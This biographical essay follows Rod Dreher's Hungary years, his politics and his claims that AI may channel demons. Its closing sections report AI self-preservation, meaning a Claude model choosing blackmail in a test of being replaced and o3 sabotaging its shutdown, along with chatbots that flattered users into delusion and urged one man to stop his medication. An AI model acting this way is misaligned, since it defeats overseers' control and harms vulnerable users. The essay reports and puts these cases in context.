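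On his blog at The American Conservative, Dreher called his role small and wrote that he had only suggested the visit. The account he later gave Marantz, which includes calls to ministers, shows that he did more. New Lines Magazine's *What Viktor Orbán's Defeat Means for the American Right* (2026) calls the Carlson visit his most consequential feat. The Conservative Political Action Conference, the American right's best-known annual gathering, began holding a version in Budapest the year after the visit. Dreher became director of the Danube Institute's "Network Project", and his job was to recruit Christian and conservative thinkers abroad.

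### Democracy under Orbán

Political scientists who study Hungary describe Orbán's rule less favourably than Dreher did. *How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy* (Kelemen, 2026) classifies his system as an electoral autocracy, in which the opposition can stand and the votes are real, but the governing party has tilted the rules, the press and public money so heavily in its favour that it rarely loses. Religion News Service's *Orbán's defeat is a defeat for Christian nationalism* (2026) reports that Fidesz, Orbán's party, designed an electoral system that could give it two-thirds of parliament on less than half the vote, and that by 2017 the government directly or indirectly controlled 90 percent of the country's media. Orbán also forced out the Central European University, which Soros had founded.

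Dreher said that within ten days of arriving he realised that "eighty, ninety per cent" of what Americans heard about Hungary was untrue. After Marantz's report appeared, he complained in The American Conservative that it left out people such as Mark, who had moved back to Hungary nine years earlier and was still glad he had. He wrote that a reader of the report would think only people who hate democracy could like Hungary.

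Mark's experience and the political scientists' findings can both be accurate, because a country can be safe and pleasant to live in while its government owns or controls most of the news. Dreher does not speak Hungarian, so he was better placed to judge daily life in Hungary than its broadcasters.

Andrew Sullivan, a conservative writer and close friend of Dreher's, made a different objection. He told Marantz that he shared the alarm about the American far left, but called it "weird, and frankly stupid" to respond by embracing an authoritarian leader and looking for an American version. Dreher's answer depends on his claim that liberal democracy is finished in any case. If it can still be repaired, conservatives don't have to choose between two illiberalisms, and those who weaken courts and newspapers are destroying protections they will need when they lose.

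### The contract

Dreher was open about Hungary paying him, according to the Washington Examiner's *Americans rally to Hungarian PM following years of influence operations*. The article quotes him as saying in May 2023 that Hungary wanted people like him to provide a "counter-narrative" to the one that prevailed in Washington and Brussels.

Hungarian freedom-of-information requests revealed the terms of Dreher's employment. *Rod Dreher Should Register as Hungary's Foreign Agent* (2023), by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American group that monitors the far right, quotes his contract for the first half of 2023. The contract paid him $8,750 a month, equivalent to $105,000 a year, when the average Hungarian earned about $17,500. It required him to nominate at least seven thinkers for a conference and to write about his experiences in Hungary for American media, in a way that served the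 institute's goals.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register and disclose the work. Josh Rosenstein, a lawyer who specialises in the act, said he would advise a client with this contract to register as a precaution. Benjamin Freeman, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, thought the contract seemed to require registration. He added that Dreher's sincerity was irrelevant, because a person's beliefs matter under the act mainly when there is no money or written agreement. Dreher did not respond to the SPLC's request for comment.

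*Hungarian government proxy is spending a fortune to influence public opinion* (2024), by the Hungarian investigative site Atlatszo, reports that the institute paid foreign researchers and speakers more than $1.64 million over three years. Spending on visiting researchers nearly quadrupled between 2022 and 2024. The foundation behind the institute had blacked out the names, but the reporters identified Dreher from the titles of his books. His 2022 contract included a grant for distributing *Live Not by Lies*, and one signed in 2023 required him to deliver his next book's manuscript by the end of the year.

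None of this shows that he wrote anything he did not believe. He had admired Orbán before the institute hired him, and even the SPLC thought his defence of Orbán was probably genuine. He was also an awkward publicist who, in early 2023, published off-the-record remarks in which Orbán said that NATO was at war with Russia and that he wanted Hungary to leave the European Union, and then had to amend the post. But the contract tied his American journalism to a client's aims, so his readers could not tell which praise he would have written anyway.

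### A pessimist close to power

In *The Benedict Option*, Dreher had expected little from politics. The 2021 New Yorker interview noted that, paradoxically, the depth of his "retreatism" had brought him close to power.

The two positions can be reconciled if Dreher saw Orbán as the protector of religious liberty he had always wanted from politics, one who gave families and churches room to do the real work. But he also wanted a government that would push back against liberal institutions, and he wanted Republicans to find "a leader with Orbán's vision".

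Hungary's experience fits *The Benedict Option* better than it fits these later hopes. Its 2011 constitution, as amended, obliges every organ of the state to protect the country's Christian culture, yet Hungary has not become a nation of churchgoers, according to the Religion News Service column. Orbán's record is harder to reconcile with *Live Not by Lies*, since Dreher spent four years working for a government that had brought most of the media under its allies' control.

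### Immigration and race

Immigration was a large part of Hungary's appeal to Dreher. He wrote in 2021 that the French, Belgians and Germans would never have accepted mass immigration from the Muslim world if they could have seen its results fifty years in advance, and that the Hungarians had learned from their example. His critics say his writing on the subject shades into racism. Linker reports that when he writes about Dreher, his most engaged readers usually reply that they once admired Dreher but now consider him a reactionary and a racist.

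Much of the argument concerns *The Camp of the Saints*, a 1973 French novel by Jean Raspail in which a fleet of poor migrants overwhelms Europe. Dreher condemned its degrading descriptions of non-Westerners and called it a bad book, aesthetically and morally. He also found "valuable" and "prophetic" lessons in it, and allowed that Raspail might be right that the West can defend itself only if it is willing to shed the migrants' blood. In 2018 Sarah Jones of The New Republic wrote that Dreher had a "race problem", and he called her a propagandist. When Orbán cited the novel in a 2022 speech about immigration and race, Dreher acknowledged that the book was racist but defended Orbán, arguing that the Hungarian word for "race" can also mean "nation".

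After a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Dreher strongly condemned the killer and parts of his ideology. But he added that the man had "legitimate, realistic concerns" about "declining numbers of ethnic Europeans" in Western countries. Several scholars later criticised an Australian university centre for inviting him to speak.

Dreher says that his views on immigration come from sympathy for poorer citizens, who he thinks bear most of its burdens, and from a wish to preserve Western traditions. Those motives may defend his arguments about wages and culture, but they do not defend the Christchurch remark, because "ethnic Europeans" classifies people by ancestry. An African Christian who settles in Budapest and raises churchgoing children would strengthen the civilization Dreher wants to save but still lower the ethnic European share of the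 population.

### Vance's rise

In the summer of 2016 Dreher promoted *Hillbilly Elegy*, JD Vance's memoir about growing up in a troubled white working-class family in Ohio. Vance was then a little-known venture capitalist, and Dreher's interview with him drew a huge readership during Trump's first presidential campaign. In his second memoir, *Communion: Finding My Way Back to Faith* (title as given in Elie, 2026, *Can J.D. Vance Serve Both God and Donald Trump?*), Vance credits that interview with launching his public career.

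Vance moved towards national conservatism soon after Dreher did. As a Senate candidate, he spoke at the movement's 2021 conference, where he said, "The professors are the enemy". Hungarians dominated the foreign contingent there, according to Type Investigations' *The New Right's Grim, Increasingly Popular Fantasies of an International Nationalism* (2022). In 2024, Vance said that the United States could learn from Orbán's treatment of universities. In 2025, as vice president, he paid tribute to Dreher at an event for the *Live Not by Lies* series at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington.

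### The Groypers

In June 2025 Dreher warned readers of The Free Press, an American news site, that the radical right was coming for their sons. He meant the Groypers, the young followers of Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist streamer who denies the Holocaust. On 27 October Tucker Carlson gave Fuentes a friendly interview. Kevin Roberts, the president of the Heritage Foundation, defended Carlson, and the American right split over whether to condemn them. Dreher, who had helped bring Carlson to Budapest, cut ties with him.

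Dreher visited Washington in early November, when Orbán was there to see Vance, and had a few minutes alone with the vice president before the Hungarian delegation arrived. In his account, quoted in Mediaite's *Conservative Writer Says He Warned JD Vance About Nick Fuentes*, he told Vance that Fuentes was a threat to the country, the Republican Party and Vance himself. Dreher would not say how Vance answered.

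Dreher (2025) made the warning public in *J.D. Vance Versus the Groypers?*, published on 12 November. An older insider had told him that "30 to 40 percent" of young Republican staff in Congress and the administration were fans or fellow travellers of Fuentes, which Dreher called "huge if true". In his newsletter he was less cautious, declaring the figure true because several young people in those circles had confirmed it.

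The number is still one man's guess. Staffers can know that many colleagues share Fuentes clips, but they cannot measure what proportion of several thousand people do, and "fellow travellers" could include anyone who laughs at the jokes. The evidence that the problem exists is better. In October 2025 Politico published leaked chats in which leaders of Young Republican groups joked about gas chambers and used racist and antisemitic insults. For *What the Crackup of the Heritage Foundation Says About the Post-Trump Right*, Zerofsky (2026) interviewed more than a dozen current and former Heritage employees and found that new hires often repeated arguments from Fuentes and Carlson that cast doubt on the history of the Holocaust.

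Dreher wrote that young Christians, especially traditionalist Catholics, were "neck-deep in anti-Semitism" and used it as a test for joining their social groups, which excluded anyone who objected to it. These groups were much like the close circles of believers he had recommended in *The Benedict Option*.

Dreher traced the movement partly to the left. In December he called the Groypers' worldview a Frankenstein's monster made from progressive ideas about race. Progressives did make racial identity more prominent, but Fuentes's antisemitism and white nationalism have a much older history on the right, which includes novels like Raspail's.

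### "Von Papen conservatism"

In his November article, Dreher called Vance the only person who could save the right from extremism. He argued that Vance had the standing to confront Fuentes and, as a white man married to an Indian American woman of another faith, represented the country's real diversity. Dreher advised patience over Carlson, Vance's friend and early supporter.

Vance did not take on the role. In December he told a conservative conference that he had no list of people to denounce and warned against "purity tests". In July 2026 Dreher published the newsletter essay "Against Vance's Von Papen Conservatism". The Bulwark's *Rod Dreher Thought JD Vance Would Save Conservatism. Oops*, from August, quotes its main charge, that Vance was neither an antisemite nor a racist but lacked "the moral courage" to offend the faction that was, and seemed to follow a rule of having no enemies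 to the right. Dreher also objected to Vance's attempts to blame Israel for the Trump administration's failures in its war with Iran, which reminded him of the German generals who blamed Jews and socialists for losing the First World War.

Franz von Papen was a conservative Catholic politician and a former chancellor of Germany. In January 1933 he persuaded President Paul von Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor, with Papen as vice-chancellor, in a cabinet where conservatives held most of the posts. Papen believed the conservatives could control Hitler and use his popularity, but within months Hitler had taken full power. Dreher's comparison therefore accuses Vance of misjudgement and weakness, not of sharing the extremists' beliefs.

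The comparison works as a warning about tolerating extremists for their votes, but it is much less accurate as a description of events. Papen brought the leader of Germany's largest party into government, whereas Fuentes has no party or office, and many of his followers despise Vance. The Bulwark, a magazine founded by conservatives who oppose Trump, called the analogy "a bit much" and said ordinary political self-interest was enough to explain Vance's conduct.

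The Bulwark's larger complaint was that Dreher had seen the truth too late and only in part. In 2024 Vance had repeated the false story that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets, and said he was willing to "create stories" to get the media's attention. When the Young Republican chats leaked, he called them the stupid jokes of "kids", though some of the participants were in their thirties. Both episodes came before Dreher's November article and should have made him doubt that Vance would confront the online right. Other items on The Bulwark's list, such as Vance's defence of the federal agents who killed two American citizens in Minneapolis, came later and cannot count against Dreher's judgement at the time. The complaint that his criticism is narrow is harder to answer, because in the essay, as The Bulwark quotes it, Dreher faults Vance for his silence about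 antisemites but does not mention Vance's remarks about Haitians.

Dreher said on a podcast that Vance "cut me off after I went to visit late last fall", and that he no longer knew whether they were friends. The two met again in Hungary in April 2026, so the break may have been more gradual than he suggests. The Bulwark mentions another possible cause, that Vance's new memoir reveals thinly disguised confidences about Dreher's private life.

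### Orbán's defeat and the return to America

Vance was in Hungary that April to campaign for Orbán, who lost the 12 April election to Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz official who had left the party over corruption. The Patriot Post's *How Hungary Matters* (2026) gives the vote as 52 percent for Magyar's Tisza party and 39 percent for Fidesz. With 97 percent of precincts counted, Tisza had 138 of the 199 seats, and turnout was close to 80 percent, according to Exiled Policy's *Authoritarianism Was Defeated in Hungary*. Scheppele (2026), in *How Viktor Orbán Loses*, argues that Magyar beat a rigged system and then benefited from it, because the rules that had magnified Orbán's victories also magnified his own.

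Dreher admitted the next day that Christian conservatives like him had "lost a big one". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Orbán's defeat offers warning signs for Trump allies* quotes him as saying that voters had rejected three years without economic growth and a leader who let his associates get rich, not nationalism or populism. He thought it tragic that Orbán lost just as the rest of Europe was coming round to his view of borders.

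The result gives Dreher some support, because Magyar is a conservative who also favours restricting immigration. The Religion News Service columnist replied that a leader's failings may be closely connected to his cause, and in Hungary they plainly were. Dreher had admired Orbán for using state power against hostile media and other institutions, but weakening the people who would expose corruption makes it easier for a government's friends to steal. The election also counts against Dreher's belief that the only choice left was between two kinds of illiberalism, since Hungarians voted out one of them in favour of a party that promised to restore the rule of law.

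Dreher at first planned to move to Vienna, but by mid-May he had a ticket to Birmingham, Alabama. In *What I Learned in Hungary*, published in The Free Press on 26 June, he concluded that Orbán's Hungary was neither the semi-fascist state its critics described nor the model its admirers saw. Dreher had been one of the most prominent of those admirers. He accused the new government of purging public life of everything Orbán had touched, and called the likely end of the Danube Institute a tragedy because it was "not particularly partisan".

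The institute's finances make that hard to accept. Atlatszo's *Just before the election, the Orbán regime distributed a fortune* (2026) reports that the institute signed contracts with foreign partners for record sums before the vote. In July Magyar's government appointed a commissioner to control spending at the parent foundation, and the institute began to let its foreign fellows go. Atlatszo's *As Orbán-allied think tank is dismantled, leaders shop its network to MAGA* (2026) reports that Dreher's contract was not among those renewed, and quotes him as writing "Hungary is over". It also reports that the institute's leaders hope to carry on through an American non-profit.

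He is now working on a book about the parallels between Germany in the 1920s and America in the 2020s. The subject grew out of the Groyper affair, which he described in UnHerd's *Inside the MAGA civil war* (2025) as a "Weimar moment", after the German republic that fell to Hitler in 1933. He does not predict an exact repetition, and said on a New York Times podcast that what he fears for the United States "might be something all American".

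## Living in Wonder: enchantment, demons and AI

During his Budapest years Dreher also wrote *Living in Wonder: Finding Mystery and Meaning in a Secular Age*, which the Christian publisher Zondervan released in October 2024. It is much less political than his previous two books. He argues that Christianity is failing in the West because people have lost the ability to perceive God, and that older forms of worship can restore that ability. He lists artificial intelligence among the dangerous substitutes for God, and in his newsletter he has suggested that demons may speak through it.

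### How the world lost its enchantment

Dreher defined enchantment for Oppenheimer as the sense that God is real and present everywhere, "filling all things". Disenchantment is the loss of that sense, and he thinks many churchgoers live with it without realizing it.

Dreher's argument in *Living in Wonder* rests on what theologians call a sacramental ontology, the view that everything that exists is a sign pointing to God. In *Make Christianity Spooky Again* (2024), a review for Christianity Today, the theologian Brad East explains that believers can use this idea in two ways. Some train themselves to notice God in ordinary things. Others insist that God still heals the sick and sends visions, and that demons still attack people. Dreher accepts both, because he thinks a miracle shows openly what is true of the world all the time. He thinks the world is already enchanted and people need only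 learn to see it, which implies that they can also see it wrongly. Other recent writers on awe recommend it mainly as a cure for burnout and loneliness.

Dreher's history of the loss of enchantment resembles that of the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, which Religion News Service's *Rod Dreher's 'Living in Wonder' is a cry for mystery* (2025) summarises. Taylor describes premodern people as "porous" because they believed that good and evil spirits acted on them directly. He describes modern people as "buffered", and says they treat the world as material for reason to control. Dreher told much the same history in *The Benedict Option*, but here he presents it as the loss of a sense of the holy. He thinks the Reformation drove that sense out of everyday life. He blames capitalism equally, for turning a world full of God into goods for sale. He sums up modernity as "exchanging meaning for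 power". He grants that the power brought medicine, wealth and the vote, but thinks the exchange is a bad one for anyone who loses God by it.

He links this history to what the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman called liquid modernity, a condition in which institutions and relationships don't stay stable for long. People in such a society have to invent themselves, and Dreher thinks this makes them lonely and anxious. He calls the internet "a vast disenchantment machine" because it encourages people to think they can be anything.

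John Beckett, a Pagan writer who reviewed the book in Patheos' *Rod Dreher, Re-enchantment, and Bad Metaphysics*, cites the scholar Jason Josephson-Storm, who argues that the West never became disenchanted because belief in spirits and magic survived. But Beckett thinks Dreher is right in a narrower sense, because people went on having strange experiences that their culture taught them to explain away.

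### Prayer, attention and beauty

Dreher's remedy begins with turning off screens and praying, preferably the Jesus Prayer, an Orthodox plea for Christ's mercy that believers repeat hundreds of times a day. A priest once told him to say it 500 times daily, and he credits it with curing him of chronic Epstein-Barr, the virus behind his mononucleosis, though he was ill with mononucleosis again in early 2026. He also recommends fasting, incense and bowing because they involve the body, and beauty because he thinks it reaches people whom argument cannot. His examples of beauty are Chartres Cathedral, Dante and the films of the Russian director Andrei Tarkovsky. The aim of all this is theosis, the union with God that he has sought since he became Orthodox.

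Dreher connects these practices with a theory of attention. He accepts that the world exists independently of us, but thinks it becomes more or less real to each person depending on the attention they give it. He supports this with the work of Tanya Luhrmann, an anthropologist who studied how evangelicals come to experience God as a person who answers them. She found that their prayer practices change people and, as Dreher acknowledges, that similar techniques work among Pagans.

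Beckett sees this as a problem for Dreher. If the same methods give Christians and Pagans the same kind of experience, then either the devil imitates God perfectly or other gods exist, and Beckett believes the latter. A third possibility is that sustained attention makes a presence feel real whether or not anyone is there. Luhrmann's findings fit all three explanations, so they support Dreher's advice about how to pray much better than his belief about who answers prayers.

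The Catholic blogger behind lessofatheory admired the book but complained in *The Old Magic is Still About* that Dreher comes close to rejecting rational argument for the faith. Near the end of the book, though, Dreher writes that mystical experience is not enough without scripture and church teaching to interpret it. This qualification matters because he believes some supernatural experiences are both real and evil.

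### False enchantment

Dreher thinks people who have lost God will look for wonder elsewhere, and he warns against the occult, psychedelic drugs and some technology, mainly AI and virtual reality. He believes that occult rituals can put people in touch with real demons and that psychedelics can open the mind to the same beings, although he also describes a good experience with LSD in college.

Dreher argues that technology belongs with them because it offers knowledge and power without the repentance and discipline that Christianity demands. He also connects it with UFOs. Drawing on the computer scientist Jacques Vallée and the Orthodox monk Seraphim Rose, he suggests that "aliens" are malicious spirits, and he expects them to play a part in a new global religion "built for the scientific age".

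The claims that the internet is disenchanting and that a chatbot is falsely enchanting fit together if life online leaves people scattered and isolated, and therefore hungry for the constant attention a chatbot offers.

Beckett objects most to Dreher's claim that people who seek enchantment outside "a clearly and uniquely Christian path" will inevitably be drawn to the demonic, and that "there is no neutral ground". Beckett fears a repeat of the Satanic Panic, the American scare of the 1980s in which prosecutors jailed innocent people over imaginary ritual abuse. Dreher was more generous when he talked to Oppenheimer. He praised Rabbi Abraham Joshua Heschel as a man enchanted by God and said he was certain that Jews also had a way to re-enchantment, which contradicts his claim in the book.

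### Deciding which stories to believe

Oppenheimer, who does not believe in spirits, asked how Dreher chose among the stories people told him, since they could not all be true. Dreher said he had left out those that did not seem true, usually because he thought the tellers had deceived themselves, and that people he knew had vouched for most of the others. He said much of the choice was intuition and he was probably wrong about some of the stories, but "In the end, though, I had to make a guess." He says he starts by doubting his own experiences, because he thinks accepting a false spiritual experience is riskier than rejecting a true one.

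Vouching is a fair test of whether someone is honest and sane, but it can't show what caused the experience. Dreher's account of his own deliverance doesn't establish a cause either. In September 2024 he asked his confessor, a priest trained as an exorcist, to pray over him in case an evil spirit was aggravating his lifelong sense of shame. He felt nothing during the twenty minutes of prayer, but woke the next morning free of a heaviness he had carried all his adult life, and was still free of it six weeks later. A secular psychologist could accept all these facts and credit the relief to the ritual and to Dreher's trust in the priest.

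East does not object to the miracles and sees no reason why any Christian should. He thinks Dreher is too confident about aliens, the government and Silicon Valley, and defers too much to insiders on these subjects. Katelyn Beaty, reviewing the book for Religion News Service, found several passages conspiratorial. She cited an exorcist quoted in the book who claims that the media, big corporations and the government support the occult. These are the better objections, because whether corporations support the occult is a question of fact that an exorcist has no special means of answering. Kirkus Reviews called *Living in Wonder* an "admittedly 'strange book'" that requires a suspension of disbelief.

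### The boy and the chatbot

Dreher raised the idea of demons in AI on Substack in 2023, when he wrote about a YouTube video by a father whose son had talked to a chatbot. According to RealClearReligion's *Is AI Demonic?* (2025), the boy asked the chatbot whether it was a disembodied spirit, and it eventually answered that it was a demon and that Satan was its father, but that it was a nice demon. The journalist John Daniel Davidson describes what appears to be the same conversation in a passage quoted in Patheos' *Are Demons Using AI?*. In his version, the boy was thirteen and the chatbot was designed to imitate celebrities. It said that it was thousands of years old and that it liked to talk through AI because it had no body, and it put a smiley face after each sentence.

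In June 2025 Dreher returned to the subject after The New York Times reported on people whose conversations with ChatGPT had led them into delusion. In the Church Times column *Are there really demons in the machine?*, Brown (2025) quotes his response. Dreher compared AI to the severed head in C. S. Lewis's novel *That Hideous Strength*, which scientists consult for wisdom without realising that demons speak through it. He wrote that AI might, "at least in part", be such a "portal of the demonic". Elsewhere he has called chatbots "high-tech Ouija boards".

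Dreher's argument is roughly that demons exist, are far more intelligent than humans and want to reach us. He thinks they can do so through objects that people consult as oracles, such as Ouija boards. Since many people now consult chatbots as oracles too, he concludes that demons may be using them.

### Testing the argument

No experiment can settle whether demons exist, but their existence is ordinary Christian teaching, and Dreher does not need AI as evidence for it. The claim that demons can work through objects also has a long history. Thomas Aquinas taught that bodiless spirits can move material things, and a spirit that can move the pointer on a Ouija board could presumably alter a calculation in a data centre.

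*Demons and ChatGPT*, a June 2025 essay in First Things that cites Dreher, starts from Augustine's account of divination. Roman diviners looked for messages in animal entrails or the flight of birds. Augustine thought these signs meant nothing in themselves, but that demons noticed which errors people were inclined to make and encouraged them. A demon could therefore exploit the person reading a chatbot's replies without interfering with the chatbot itself. The essay concludes that nobody can tell whether a demon is involved in any given case, and that the "spirit" users sense is their own appetite reflected back at them.

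Under Augustine's theory, a complete technical explanation of a chatbot's answer would not refute the literal claim. But the theory also leaves no reason to single out AI, since demons could exploit readers of a horoscope, a newspaper or a newsletter in the same way.

Dreher's claim would be more distinctive if chatbots showed signs of a demon, but the boy's conversation is poor evidence of that. A language model continues the text it is given in ways its training has made likely, and its training material includes many stories about demons. A chatbot designed to play characters is especially likely to adopt a role. The boy suggested that he was talking to a disembodied spirit, and the chatbot responded as one. Brown says more generally that training primes these systems to pick up on users' cues and respond to suit them.

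In one of the cases in The New York Times, a man asked ChatGPT soon after a bad break-up whether he was living in a simulation. It replied that the world had been built to contain him, and advised him to stop taking his anxiety medication, take more ketamine and see less of his friends. When he grew suspicious, it said it had lied and suggested that he contact the press. He still believes he is talking to a sentient being. The chatbot agreed with him both when he believed the theory and when he doubted it, so neither its original claims nor its confession should count as testimony about what it is.

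Better evidence would be hard to find, because the traditional Catholic signs of possession include speaking languages the person never learned and knowing hidden or distant things. A chatbot routinely does something like both because of how its makers trained it. The Ouija board comparison is also awkward for Dreher, since psychologists explain the board's messages by small movements that the players make without noticing. People who feel a presence in a chatbot may likewise be unknowingly supplying it themselves. Dreher's own theory of attention helps to explain how, since it suggests that hours of intimate conversation can make a machine feel like someone in much the same way that hours of prayer can make God feel real.

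The best supported part of the argument is that people treat chatbots as oracles. In another column, *AIs awaken 'demigods' (or so they say . . .)*, Brown reported that the moderator of a Reddit forum for AI enthusiasts had banned more than 100 users whose conversations had convinced them that they had created a god or become one. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) gives a milder example, a chatbot Jesus that takes confessions. In a more extreme case, a mother of two who believed she had discovered "interdimensional communication" faced a charge of domestic assault within three months.

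*From chatbots to astral intelligences* (Treasure, 2025) describes people who have built AI into their spiritual beliefs without signs of paranoia or delusion. Some people with such beliefs work in the industry. BreakPoint's *Is Artificial Intelligence Connecting Humans to Demons?* mentions a specialist in AI and quantum computing who believes that superintelligent, bodiless beings can communicate through quantum computers. Her case comes from Diana Pasulka, a scholar of religion whose work also informs Dreher's chapter on UFOs. It is evidence of a new kind of religious belief, but not that such beings exist.

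### The Christian case for taking it seriously

Brad Edwards, a pastor in Colorado, argued in Christianity Today's *Why the Church Matters More Than Ever* (2026) that Christians cannot simply dismiss Dreher's reports of "evil discarnate intelligences" using AI. He asks why ones and zeros can't be a gateway to dark forces if cardboard and plastic can. He also sees no reason for the Bible to forbid divination unless it carries a spiritual risk. When a member of his church asked its teenagers where they took questions their parents couldn't answer, about a quarter said ChatGPT. Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist who left Wicca for Orthodoxy and whom Dreher interviews in *Living in Wonder*, goes further and sees the internet as a giant Ouija board and AI as an invocation (Moore, *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI*, 2025).

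Edwards is right that someone who believes in demons and fears Ouija boards has no principled reason to exempt software. This makes the idea consistent with Christian belief, but not necessarily likely. The practical advice hardly depends on whether the idea is true. Brown, who leaves the question of demons open, thinks remembering that some spirits lie could help people who already believe in them. He also thinks endlessly hearing what we want to hear is bad for us, whoever says it.

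### The Atlantic profile and Dreher's reply

Worth, who is neither religious nor conservative, spent five days with Dreher in France for his 2026 profile and joined him at the start of the annual pilgrimage to Chartres. Young French Catholics rushed up to greet Dreher, and his warnings about demons in phones and laptops seemed to appeal to them. Worth came to think that Dreher's talk of demons was partly a metaphor for the psychic disturbances of the age.

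Dreher answered in February 2026 in *The Atlantic Profiles Your Working Boy*. He first thought Worth had got this wrong, since he "absolutely" believes in demons, but on reflection he found it plausible. He wrote that AI "could be — could be — a vector for literal demons", and that even if it was not, people would come to treat it as "a kind of god, or demon".

The second half of that sentence is a prediction about human behaviour. An atheist could accept it, and cases from the past two years show it already coming true for some people. But it does not support the first half, because people would treat a persuasive machine as a god whether or not a demon was behind it. Dreher does not always separate the two claims. In the same post he quotes Worth's statement that he often speaks of AI as a portal to the demonic and feels similarly about the trans-rights movement, and comments "All true".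 It matters which he means. Calling a chatbot literally demonic is at worst a mistake about a machine, but Beckett's fear of a new panic applies more strongly when the word is used of a political movement, because a movement is made up of people.

Worth also wrote that Dreher wants his country to turn back to pre-Enlightenment Christian Europe. Dreher basically agreed, but said that nobody who believes in free speech, democracy and religious liberty, as he does, can be entirely against the Enlightenment. He objects mainly to its approach to spirituality and metaphysics. This position is coherent, since Christians had their own arguments for liberty of conscience. It is harder to reconcile with his claim that there is no neutral ground, because religious liberty requires the state to provide some.

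### "Nothing is going to stop this"

In the same post Dreher reproduced a list, viewed three million times on X, of alarming AI incidents. The list included claims that a Claude model had chosen blackmail in 84 percent of tests, that DeepSeek's model had let a trapped man die in 94 percent of simulations, and that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Another item concerned praise of Hitler by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company. Dreher warns against using chatbots as oracles, but he assured readers that the claims were true because Grok had confirmed them.

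The blackmail figure is genuine and comes from the safety report that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Testers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it emails revealing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, the model preferred to plead its case by email. The list omitted that Anthropic had invented the company and the affair and had ruled out the milder options. The result is still a good reason to worry about AI, but it does not require a demonic explanation, and Dreher does not try to connect it to demons.

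He concluded that "we all agree" that nothing will stop AI, even if it is bad for us, because it is human nature to keep going. In 2024 he had told Oppenheimer that surrendering our humanity to technology, and to AI in particular, was the most dangerous thing facing humanity, and that neither the left nor the right was ready to resist it. He proposed no law or regulator on either occasion. He thinks the biblical belief that people are made in God's image and are also capable of great evil could restrain them, but he fears that most of them are forgetting it.

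This applies the pessimism about politics in *The Benedict Option* to machines. Plenty of people do not share it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that in 2026 about 1,300 employees, including senior staff at all the major Western AI companies, asked the US government to help them pace the technology's progress. Governments may refuse, but many people building AI evidently think its speed is still a political choice.
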